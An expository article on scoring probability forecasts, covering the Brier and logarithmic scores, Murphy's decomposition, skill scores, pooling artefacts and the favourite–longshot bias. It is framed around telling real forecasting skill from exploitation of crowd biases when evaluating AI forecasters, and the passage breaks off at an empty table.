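# Forecasting skill and the exploitation of other forecasters' biases in evaluations of AI forecasting

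## Probability forecasts, crowds and market prices

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 20% chance that a government falls before June. Weather forecasters have issued them for decades, intelligence agencies pay for them, and traders on prediction markets produce them as a by-product of betting. More recently, language models have begun to produce them too. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these forecasters needs to test it on settled questions, meaning questions whose answers are now known.

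Evaluators can learn very little about a forecaster from one settled question. If the day stays dry after a 70% forecast of rain, the forecaster may still have been right, because a sound 70% forecast misses three times in ten. Evaluators therefore collect hundreds of settled questions and combine the results into a single score. That score is easy to misread, because a forecaster can earn a good one by knowing a lot about the events or by knowing which way other forecasters tend to be wrong.

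### Scoring a probability

The usual number is the Brier score. Take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better by forecasting 0.5 every time.

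The score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so every score is twice what it would be today. In his worked example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. On the modern scale, his forecaster scored about 0.095. Somebody who couldn't tell one day from another would have scored 0.21 by forecasting 30% every time, or 0.22 by forecasting a long-run frequency of 20%. A simple forecast used for comparison like this is called a reference forecast.

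Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system". He remarked that they often find it easier to work out what a forecast will do to their score than to work out the weather. His score removes one temptation of this kind. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and since only the first term on the right depends on p, the best report is p = q. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Plenty of natural-looking scores lack it. With the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 70% expects to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

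However, properness only guarantees that forecasters have an incentive to report what they believe, regardless of how they formed that belief.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, traces to a 1952 paper by Good. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

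With the logarithmic score, higher is better and zero is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Like the Brier score, this rule is proper, but the two differ in how they treat probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

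Neither score shows why a forecast did well or badly. Brier saw this problem in a longer series of 85 rain forecasts. The stated probabilities were somewhat related to how often it rained, but he thought the forecaster should adjust his scale. Recalibration means changing probabilities by a fixed rule, without any new facts about the event. Meteorologists later found a way to split the Brier score so that one part measures the need for recalibration.

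### Reading a price as a probability

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, use an outbreak of bird flu as their example. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents by buying the contract at 30 cents or selling it at 50. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance. People therefore often read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

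On an order book, traders post offers to buy or sell, and a trade happens only when another trader accepts one. An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of each trade, and its sponsor covers any losses.

A prediction market often has no single price. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a market on Kalshi, a US exchange that runs an order book, on whether monthly inflation in April 2025 would exceed 0.3%. Six days before the announcement, a Yes contract cost 32 cents and a No contract cost 72 cents, $1.04 for the pair, and the last Yes trade had been at 28 cents. The "market probability" was therefore 28%, 30% or 32%, depending on whether it was taken from the last trade, the midpoint or the asking price. Kalshi displays the last trade. Polymarket, its largest rival, displays the midpoint between the best offers to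 buy and to sell (34 and 40 cents appear as 37%) but switches to the last trade when the gap is wider than 10 cents. A difference of a few cents matters little for a contract near 50 cents but can double the forecast for one that trades at 3 cents.

The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2004 that nobody had shown a market price to be the traders' average belief, and he gave a model in which the two can be far apart. In his model, every trader stakes a whole budget on either Yes or No. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys about three Yes contracts but only one and a half No contracts, so the market balances only when twice as many traders bet on No as on Yes. This means that about a third of traders believe the chance is above 33%. The price doesn't show how far each trader's belief is from 33%, so the average belief could lie anywhere from about 11% to 55%.

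Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that real traders are more cautious than Manski assumed. If traders value money logarithmically, so that each further dollar matters less the more they have, then a trader with wealth y and belief q who faces a price π will want y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts. This demand rises linearly with belief, so when purchases equal sales, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. Under other assumptions about caution, the price differs from the average belief, but typically by no more than one percentage point when beliefs span about ten points. The gap is widest for prices near 0 and 1. Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), replied to Manski more bluntly that defenders of market prices claim that they predict events well, not that they equal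 the average belief.

The data mostly support that claim. Across more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025, Bürgi and colleagues found that events with higher prices happened more often, and that prices became more accurate as closing time approached. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. People who bought contracts at under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who bought at above 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias, and racetrack bettors showed it long before prediction markets existed.

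It is less clear how far the pattern carries over to other markets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million Polymarket trades to compute what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it to the end. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, but the margin of error included zero. Giving every contract equal weight reduced the loss to 6.3 cents. Grouping related contracts, such as those for all the candidates in one election, and giving each group equal weight turned the loss into a gain of 4.1 cents. Longshots in sports made money, so a trader who had learned to sell longshots on Kalshi would on average have lost money doing the same with Polymarket's sports contracts.

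Other work finds the errors moving around in the same way:

- On 23 million Kalshi trades on who would win a game, Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that prices matched frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life and departed from them sharply near the end. Contracts that pay only if several separate bets all win cost more than the prices of those bets imply.
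- *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares Kalshi with Polymarket and finds that the match between price and frequency varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trade.
- An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found that heavier trading went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more. Thinly traded markets can miss badly: one Kalshi contract on German COVID cases stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and paid out.

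Market prices are decent forecasts, but some of their errors follow a pattern that anyone with the trading records can find.

### Superforecasters and language models

A crowd can also forecast without trading. Each member states a probability, and an organiser takes the median or some other average. A crowd price is a market price or a crowd median, read as a probability.

The best-known human forecasters come from contests of this sort. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community funded five university groups to forecast hundreds of geopolitical questions, and the Brier score decided the winner. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, won every year with volunteers. Its most accurate 2% of forecasters in each tournament year were called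 superforecasters and put into teams with one another. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that they stayed accurate for two years, when mere luck would have faded. The 2% is still only a cut-off. As the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out, any group of forecasters has a top 2%, and nothing in the data suggests that superforecasters are a separate kind of person.

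The project averaged its forecasters' answers and then often moved the average further from 50%, so that 70% might become 90%. The justification is that when people each hold different evidence, their combined evidence warrants more confidence than any of them has alone. This adjustment made the larger crowd's forecasts more accurate without adding any new information about the events. Teams of superforecasters didn't need it because they had already shared what they knew.

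A language-model forecaster is a language model set up to answer such questions with probabilities, usually with a search tool and often by combining the answers from several runs. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, contrasts systems that gather evidence and revise their forecast over many steps with the older practice of asking the model once. *TimeSeek* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which the model reads the question and can search any number of times before giving a probability. Because the test used past dates, the search tool returned only pages from before each date. The researchers also withheld the market price so that the model could not anchor on it.

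*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a supervising model reconciles several forecasts of the same event, and a statistical correction then adjusts the result for the biases of language models. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a public benchmark. On a harder set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone.

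### Score, profit and rank

Evaluators judge all these forecasters by score, by profit or by rank.

A score that compares forecasts with outcomes means little without a reference forecast, because some questions are much easier than others. If 3% of a set of longshots come true, someone who forecasts 3% for every question gets a Brier score of 0.029, which would be excellent on a set of close elections.

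Profit measures what a forecaster makes by trading against the crowd price. Hanson proposed an automated market maker in which profit equals the improvement in score, because it pays each trader the score of the new price minus the score of the old one. With the logarithmic score, a trader who moves the price from 40% to 60% gains 0.41 units if the event happens and loses 0.41 if it does not. On an order book, profit does not have to match the improvement in score, because it also depends on how much people stake and who takes the other side.

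"Superforecaster" is a rank among competitors, and many tournaments now use peer scores, which compare each participant with the others on the same question. An Asterisk article by the person who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch also reports a relative result. In 2024 the company entered AI forecasters in a play-money market, and they outperformed most of the human traders there.

Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a 5-cent contract that wins only 3% of the time. Someone who has noticed this can forecast 3% whenever the price is 5 cents. Over enough contracts, they will beat the market's Brier score by 0.0004 per question and tend to finish ahead of everyone who copied the price. They can also buy No at 95 cents and make about 2% before fees. They can do all this without reading what the contracts are about. Someone who had studied every event might have the same record, so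 beating the crowd doesn't by itself show whether a forecaster knew more about the events or only about the crowd.

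## How meteorologists split a forecast score into parts

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. He had studied the weather map twice a day from March to May and marked each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. He was right 96.6% of the time. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that Finley could have been right 98.2% of the time without "any study of the meteorological record", by always forecasting "no tornado".

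Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the 2,803 forecasts like this:

| | Tornado happened | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were forecasts of no tornado. But he did know something about tornadoes, since they followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and less than 1% of the others. Someone who always forecast "no tornado" would never warn anybody.

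Several people tried to find a fairer number. Gilbert calculated that 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random would have caught about 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes. He subtracted these lucky hits from Finley's total and arrived at a "ratio of success" of 22%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random guesser had made the rest. Finley's results fit such a mixture if the infallible forecaster made 52% of the forecasts. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 14% using his own measure. He also thought that averaging over such different kinds of forecast was pointless, and that correcting the average for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

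So the same forecasts were 97%, 52%, 22% or 14% successful, depending on the formula. Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle disagreed about the arithmetic, but they all compared Finley with somebody who was guessing. A few years later the meteorologist Clayton suggested a tougher comparison. He argued that everyone ought to know the climate where they live, so a forecast is only worth having if it beats "well known, or easily ascertained climatic facts". In modern terms, he wanted the long-run frequency as the reference forecast.

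### Calibration error, resolution and uncertainty

Finley could only say yes or no. A forecaster who states probabilities can go wrong in more ways, and a single score mixes them together. Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, found a way to separate them. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), he showed that

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

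To compute the terms, sort the forecasts into groups, so that every forecast in group k gives the same probability p_k. Let w_k be the share of all forecasts that fall in the group, f_k the fraction of them for which the event happened, and f the fraction for which it happened overall. Then

calibration error = Σ w_k (p_k − f_k)²

resolution = Σ w_k (f_k − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

The calibration error is zero if it rains on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. Resolution is high if the frequency of rain differs a lot between days with different forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. It is 0.25 when they happen half the time and shrinks towards zero as they become very rare or very common. It equals the Brier score of someone who forecasts the overall frequency every time.

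The names of the parts vary. Murphy called the calibration error "reliability", although a higher value means worse calibration. Recent papers such as *Calibration in Context* (2026) use "miscalibration" for calibration error and "discrimination" for resolution.

The proof is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a compact version. In group k, the forecasts score (1 − p_k)² when the event happens and p_k² when it doesn't, so their average score is

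f_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − f_k)p_k² = (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k)

The same algebra shows that the Brier score is proper, with the forecaster's belief in place of the observed frequency. Averaged over the groups with weights w_k, the terms (p_k − f_k)² give the calibration error. The remaining terms average to Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k), which equals f − Σ w_k f_k². The average of a set of squares is the square of the average plus the variance, which here is the resolution, so Σ w_k f_k² = f² + resolution. The remainder is therefore f − f² − resolution, or uncertainty − resolution.

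Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 50 days, 5 of which are wet, and a 50% chance on another 50 days, 25 of which are wet. It rains on 30 of the 100 days, so the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The resolution is ½(0.1 − 0.3)² + ½(0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. The calibration error is zero because it rains exactly as often as forecast in each group. The Brier score is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17.

If the forecaster sorts the days the same way but says 0% and 60%, the resolution is still 0.04, but each forecast is now ten percentage points off. This makes the calibration error 0.1² = 0.01 and raises the score to 0.18. The table adds two more forecasters for the same 100 days.

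| Forecast on the 50 drier days | Forecast on the 50 wetter days | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one day from another. The forecaster in the bottom row sorts the days into the right two groups but gives each group the other's probability. This forecaster has the worst score in the table but the same resolution as the best, because anyone who noticed the mistake could correct it by swapping the two probabilities.

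Swapping the numbers is a recalibration, and so is changing 0% to 10% and 60% to 50%. Recalibrating requires only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and some confidence that the forecaster will keep making the same mistake. It can't raise the resolution, because a fixed rule changes all the days with the same forecast in the same way, so it can only leave the groups as they are or merge them. Zhu and Ebert, of the US and Australian weather centres, write that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve resolution. Improving resolution requires more information that separates the wet days from the dry ones.

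Splitting Finley's score this way shows that his forecasts carried some information but were badly overconfident. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, against 0.018 for always saying "no tornado". His resolution is 0.0025 and his calibration error is 0.0186, almost all of it from claiming certainty when the chance of a tornado was 28%. If he had said 28% instead of "tornado" and 0.85% instead of "no tornado", he would have scored 0.015, which is better than always saying "no tornado". His resolution divided by the uncertainty is 0.142, exactly Doolittle's number from 1885. Doolittle's measure also gives full marks to a forecaster who is wrong every time, as the bottom row of the table shows.

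The split doesn't depend on squared errors. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, rewrites it as differences between the scores of three sets of forecasts:

- calibration error = score of the forecasts as issued − score after recalibration
- resolution = score of the reference forecast − score after recalibration
- uncertainty = score of the reference forecast

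With the 0% and 60% forecasts, these come to 0.18 − 0.17, 0.21 − 0.17 and 0.21, as before. An evaluator can put any other score into the same three lines, changing the sign of the differences if higher scores are better. With the logarithmic score, the forecaster who says 10% and 50% averages −0.51, and the one who always says 30% averages −0.61, so the resolution is 0.10. The forecaster who says 0% and 60% knows just as much about the weather but gets minus infinity, because it rained on five of the 0% days. Miscalibration added only 0.01 to the same forecaster's Brier score.

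Jochen Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score splits in this way. He also proved that a better-informed forecast has at least as much resolution as a worse-informed one under any proper score. Forecast A counts as better informed than forecast B only if adding noise to A could produce B. Many pairs of forecasters don't meet this condition. One may know more about elections and the other more about wars, for example, and different scores can then rank them differently.

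### Skill scores and the choice of reference forecast

A Brier score of 0.17 is good for the 100 days above and would be terrible for tornadoes. Meteorologists therefore often report a skill score, which is the proportional improvement over a reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts / Brier score of the reference forecast)

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, one who matches the reference has 0, and one who does worse than the reference has a negative score. If the reference is the overall frequency in the same data, its Brier score equals the uncertainty, so the skill score is (resolution − calibration error) / uncertainty. The forecaster who says 10% and 50% has a skill score of 0.04/0.21 = 0.19, and the one who says 0% and 60% has 0.03/0.21 = 0.14.

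*Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, lists the usual reference forecasts as random chance, the long-run frequency and persistence. Persistence means forecasting that conditions will stay the same, such as predicting rain tomorrow because it rained today. It is often hard to beat over short periods.

The frequency used as a reference forecast can come from the forecast period or from earlier years. Clayton complained in 1889 that Gilbert's measure used the forecast period. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, always forecasting 30%, the frequency on those ten occasions, scored slightly better than always forecasting the long-run 20%, but nobody could have known the 30% figure beforehand. A reference forecast taken from the test data therefore uses some information about the outcomes that wasn't available in advance. In small samples,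 this makes real forecasters look worse than they are.

Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever people would use if they didn't have the forecasts, and that the long-run frequency is often a poor choice. He tested forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend. His score adds up the Brier-style squared error over every possible temperature threshold, and lower is better. The forecasts scored 0.138. A forecast that gave every summer the spread of temperatures over the whole period scored 0.215, and a persistence forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.179. The skill score is 36% against the long-run record but 23% against persistence. Switching the reference to persistence also reduced the resolution of the same forecasts from 0.079 to 0.043, because part of their apparent insight into particular summers came from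 knowing that summers were getting warmer.

When people are already betting on an event, the market price is the obvious baseline, and it is usually much harder to beat than a long-run frequency.

### False skill from pooling

A badly chosen reference can make a forecaster with no skill appear skilled. For example, suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 90% of days in another. A forecaster who knows only these two numbers says 10% every day in the dry town and 90% every day in the wet one. The Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both towns.

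Now suppose an evaluator pools the two towns. It rained on half of all the days, so the reference forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25. The skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. That is high for a weather forecast, yet the forecaster couldn't tell wet days from dry ones within either town. Murphy's three terms don't reveal the problem. The calibration error is zero, and the resolution is 0.16 because the forecaster did sort the days into groups with different frequencies of rain, using only the name of the town.

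Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, simulated this on an imaginary planet with two islands. They drew each day's temperature at random around the island's own average, then drew 100 forecasts for that day from the same distribution, so the forecasts held no information about the day beyond the island's usual temperatures. They scored the forecasts on whether the temperature would be above zero. Over 40,000 days, the skill score was zero when the islands had the same average temperature, and it rose as the averages moved apart. When the averages were very far apart, the random forecasts looked nearly perfect.

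Pooling also makes it harder to recognise skilled forecasters. Suppose a second forecaster studies the daily weather in both towns and lowers the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.06. Measured against each town's own frequency, this forecaster has a skill score of 0.33, compared with zero for the one who only knew the climate. In the pooled data their skill scores are 0.76 and 0.64, and someone glancing at a league table might think they were about equally good.

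Places where an event is common can also dominate a pooled score. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of precipitation forecasts for the United States, counting more than 5 mm in a day as an event. They used the measure Gilbert invented for Finley's tornado forecasts, which weather services now call the equitable threat score. The score was about 0.42 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six groups by how often such days occur, scored each group separately and averaged the results. The pooled score was higher because the forecasts did best in the wet places, which supplied most of the events.

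Hamill and Juras suggest two remedies. Evaluators can score each group separately against its own frequency, as with the six groups. They can also redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example by asking whether a day will be warmer than usual for that island. Both methods are less reliable when groups are small, because the frequencies are noisy. Whichever method evaluators choose, Hamill and Juras advise them to test it first on a forecaster with no skill and check that the result is zero.

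This problem also arises outside weather forecasting. A set of forecasting questions might be half longshots, of which 10% come true, and half near-certainties, of which 90% do. A forecaster who can recognise which kind a question is, perhaps from its wording, can get a skill score of 0.64 against the pooled frequency by forecasting 10% for every longshot and 90% for every near-certainty. That is a real ability, and it may be useful to someone with no other source of forecasts. But that score reveals very little about whether the forecaster can tell which longshots will come true.

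### Consistency, quality and value

Scores of this kind measure only one of the things people mean by a good forecast. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three:

- Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster actually believes.
- Quality is the match between the forecasts and what happens.
- Value is the benefit that people get from using the forecasts to make decisions.

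A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be consistent, that is, to report what they believe. An evaluator usually can't check whether they do, because the evaluator has only the forecasts and the weather. When Brooks and Doswell (1996) went through Murphy's list in a study of weather forecasts, they wrote that they could not say anything about consistency.

The Brier score, its three terms and the skill score all measure a forecast's quality, but its value depends on who is using it. Suppose a fruit grower loses $100 whenever rain falls on an uncovered crop and can cover it for $20 a day. Covering is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Over the 100 days in the worked example, a grower who follows the 10% and 50% forecasts spends $1,000 covering the crop on 50 days and loses $500 on the five wet days among the rest, for a total of $1,500. The 0% and 60% forecasts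 lead to the same decisions and the same total, so their calibration error costs this grower nothing. Without any day-to-day forecast, the grower would cover the crop every day for $2,000, so the forecasts' resolution is worth $500.

A neighbour can cover the same crop for $5 a day, so covering pays whenever the chance is above 5%. She covers it every day if she gets either the 10% and 50% forecasts or a constant 30%, and she spends $500. If she trusts the 0% and 60% forecasts, she leaves the crop uncovered on the 0% days, spends $250 on covers and loses $500 in ruined fruit. That is $250 more than with the constant 30%, even though the 0% and 60% forecasts have a better Brier score (0.18 against 0.21).

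Murphy had cases like this in mind when he wrote that quality and value are related nonlinearly, and that higher quality on a single measure doesn't always bring higher value. People had thought about value since the Finley affair. Peirce's 1884 paper includes a formula for the average profit per forecast. In 1890 Nichols argued that the national weather service should be judged by its value to the community, compared with what people could do using experience and the look of the sky. A trader's profit is also value in Murphy's sense, and it depends on much besides the quality of the trader's forecasts.

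### What grouping, small samples and ratios do to the numbers

Murphy's identity is exact when forecasters use a few round numbers, as weather forecasters traditionally did. But a computer model might give 37.2% one day and 36.8% the next, so evaluators usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 30–40%, and treat each bin as a group with a single average forecast. The results then depend on which bins they choose.

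If all 100 days from the forecaster who said 0% and 60% go into one bin, the average forecast is 30% and it rained on 30% of days, so the calibration error appears to be zero. The resolution is also zero, because there is only one group. The three terms add up to 0.21, but the real Brier score is 0.18. Using a single bin cancels the overforecast against the underforecast and hides the forecaster's ability to separate wet days from dry ones.

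In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) showed that binned forecasts need two terms beyond Murphy's three, one for how much the forecasts vary within each bin and one for how closely that variation follows the outcomes. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal, which had an overall Brier score of 0.19. Calibration error and resolution both rose as the number of bins increased from one to ten. With very few bins, the sum of Murphy's three terms exceeded the Brier score by as much as 25%. When they added the two extra terms to the resolution, the total barely changed with the number of bins. This adjusted resolution is safer to quote for a forecaster who uses many different probabilities.

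Very narrow bins cause a different problem. In the extreme case, each forecast has its own bin, where the event happened either 0% or 100% of the time. The resolution then equals the uncertainty, as if the forecaster had sorted the events perfectly, and the entire Brier score counts as calibration error. This would happen even if the forecasts were random numbers.

Milder versions of this are common in small samples. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% every day, and someone randomly assigns ten different forecasts to 100 days, ten days each. By luck, some forecasts will have more wet days than others. The average resolution from luck alone is (number of groups − 1) × 0.21/100, or about 0.019, which is nearly half the genuine resolution of the forecaster in the worked example. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten groups of this size would show a calibration error of about 0.02 on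 average. Bröcker showed in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* that the sample version of the split generally overestimates how good the forecasts would be after recalibration, because the recalibration is fitted to the same outcomes it is judged on.

It helps to use a recalibration with fewer parameters. Siegert mentions fitting a smooth curve instead of estimating a separate frequency for each bin. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) uses a straight line, which has only two parameters, and adds statistical theory for judging how much of a difference between forecasters could be due to chance. However, a straight line can't correct a curved pattern of errors, such as forecasts that are too low at 10%, right at 50% and too low again at 90%.

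The skill score also has problems, mostly because it divides by the reference forecaster's error. In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) considered two equally accurate forecasters who each make N forecasts of a quantity such as temperature, with random errors of the same typical size. If one serves as the reference, the other's skill score should be zero, but its average is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for 100. This happens because the reference forecaster sometimes has a lucky run, and dividing by a very small error makes the other's score extremely negative. An unlucky run doesn't raise the score as much. Wheatcroft also found a bias in simulations with the Brier and logarithmic scores.

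He also objects to the top of the scale. A skill score of 1 requires a forecaster to know every outcome for certain, which isn't possible with weather. If nobody could score better than 0.17 on the 100 days above with the instruments available, then 0.19 is the highest possible skill score, and describing it as 19% of the way to perfection is misleading.

Wheatcroft prefers to report the plain difference between the two scores, which has no such bias and is easy to test for significance. That seems right when two forecasters have answered the same questions. The difference is less helpful across different sets of questions, because an improvement of 0.01 is a third of the Brier score for events that happen 3% of the time but a small fraction of it for events that are close to a coin flip.

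## Correcting a crowd's errors and knowing more about the world

Two forecasters can improve on a market's Brier score by the same amount for different reasons. For example, two markets might each cover 100 events, half of which happen.

In the first market, traders price 50 events at 20% and the other 50 at 80%. The events priced at 20% happen 10% of the time, and those priced at 80% happen 90% of the time. Forecaster A has noticed this in the trading records, so A forecasts 10% whenever the price is 20% and 90% whenever it is 80%, without reading what the events are.

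In the second market, the prices are 10% and 90%, and the events happen exactly that often. Forecaster B has studied the events. Among the 50 priced at 10%, B picks out 25 that never happen and 25 that happen 20% of the time. Among the 50 priced at 90%, B picks out 25 that happen 80% of the time and 25 that always happen.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Average profit per contract |
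|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in A's market | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 | |
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 10 cents |
| Prices in B's market | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | |
| Forecaster B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 10 cents |

A makes money by selling the 20-cent contracts, which are worth 10 cents, and buying the 80-cent contracts, which are worth 90 cents. B sells the 10-cent contracts that never pay and buys the ones worth 20 cents. B also sells the overpriced 90-cent contracts and buys the underpriced ones.

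If the price is π and such events happen with frequency f, a forecaster who says f instead of π improves the expected Brier score by (π − f)² and can earn |π − f| by trading one contract. Neither amount depends on how the forecaster found f. In both markets, the price is ten points away from the forecast on every event, so A and B get the same reward. Only Murphy's decomposition distinguishes them, because A removes calibration error and B adds resolution.

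The logarithmic score does favour B, who gains 0.075 per event against A's 0.037, mostly because of B's correct forecasts of 0% and 100%. But A would gain as much as B if the first market were slightly more biased, with prices of about 25% and 75%. So a larger gain in this score doesn't show that a forecaster is better informed either.

An evaluator can remove A's advantage by recalibrating the market prices before comparing them with the forecasts. The recalibrated prices in the first market score 0.09, the same as A, while B still beats the second market by 0.01. B's forecasts have added information, meaning that they help predict the outcomes even when the recalibrated crowd price is already known. Statistical tests for added information build on this comparison.

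### Why longshots cost too much

Prices in A's market are too close to 50%, as in the favourite–longshot bias. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, measured this bias using every US horse race run between 1992 and 2001, in which horses made 6.4 million starts. Bets on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, bets on random horses lost 23%, and bets on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. Even bets on favourites lost money after the track took its cut, so someone who knew about the bias could have made better forecasts than the odds without being able to profit.

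Economists have two main explanations for why bettors back longshots despite their worse average return. Bettors may know the true chances but enjoy risk, or they may misjudge small probabilities and treat a 1% chance as if it were 2%. Data from simple bets on the winner can't show which explanation is right, because either one can fit any pattern of returns.

Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to more complicated bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor picks the first two horses in order. Suppose horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1, so the odds imply chances of 20% and 10%. If A wins, B's chance of coming second among the remaining horses is 0.10/0.80 = 12.5%. The chance of A finishing first and B second is therefore 20% × 12.5% = 2.5%, or odds of 39/1. For the opposite order, the same calculation gives 44/1. These are the average odds that Snowberg and Wolfers found for such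 pairs.

Bettors seem to have judged exactas one horse at a time, and people misjudge horses at 4/1 and 9/1 to a similar degree. If bettors loved risk, they would have treated a 39/1 exacta like any other 39/1 longshot and accepted a poor return on it. Across about 198,000 exactas, the misperception model's prices were off by 28% on average and the risk-love model's by 34%. For trifectas, which name the first three horses in order, the errors were 57% and 100%. The test assumes that bettors judge these combinations in steps. It can't distinguish risk-lovers from bettors who misjudge the probability of the whole combination at once.

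Bürgi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Kalshi. In their model, traders' average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so on average they treat a 5% chance as about 9%. With that small error and ordinary disagreement among traders, the model reproduces the large losses on cheap contracts. Without the error, it wrongly predicts that people who post offers to buy cheap contracts will make a profit.

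Lost interest may also distort the prices of long-dated contracts. A contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 95 cents to someone who could earn 5% interest elsewhere. Page and Clemen (2013) showed that when an exchange pays no interest, traders whose beliefs are close to the price stay out of the market. More of them stay out on the favourite's side, because favourites tie up more money, and this pushes the price towards 50%.

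A can use the same correction whichever explanation is right, but when it will stop working depends on the explanation. A bias caused by waiting for the payout should shrink as the closing date approaches. One caused by misjudgment might fade as traders learn, but bettors who enjoy longshots have no reason to change how they bet.

### How far one correction carries

Researchers often describe the size of such a bias with a single number, the slope b in

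log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price

where the odds are p/(1 − p) and a captures any general lean towards Yes or No. If a is zero, a slope of 1 means that the prices are calibrated. With a slope above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and with a slope below 1 they are too extreme. A's correction, from 20% to 10% and from 80% to 90%, has a slope of about 1.58.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* estimates this slope for different subjects on Kalshi and different times before the market closes:

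| | Last hour | 1–2 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
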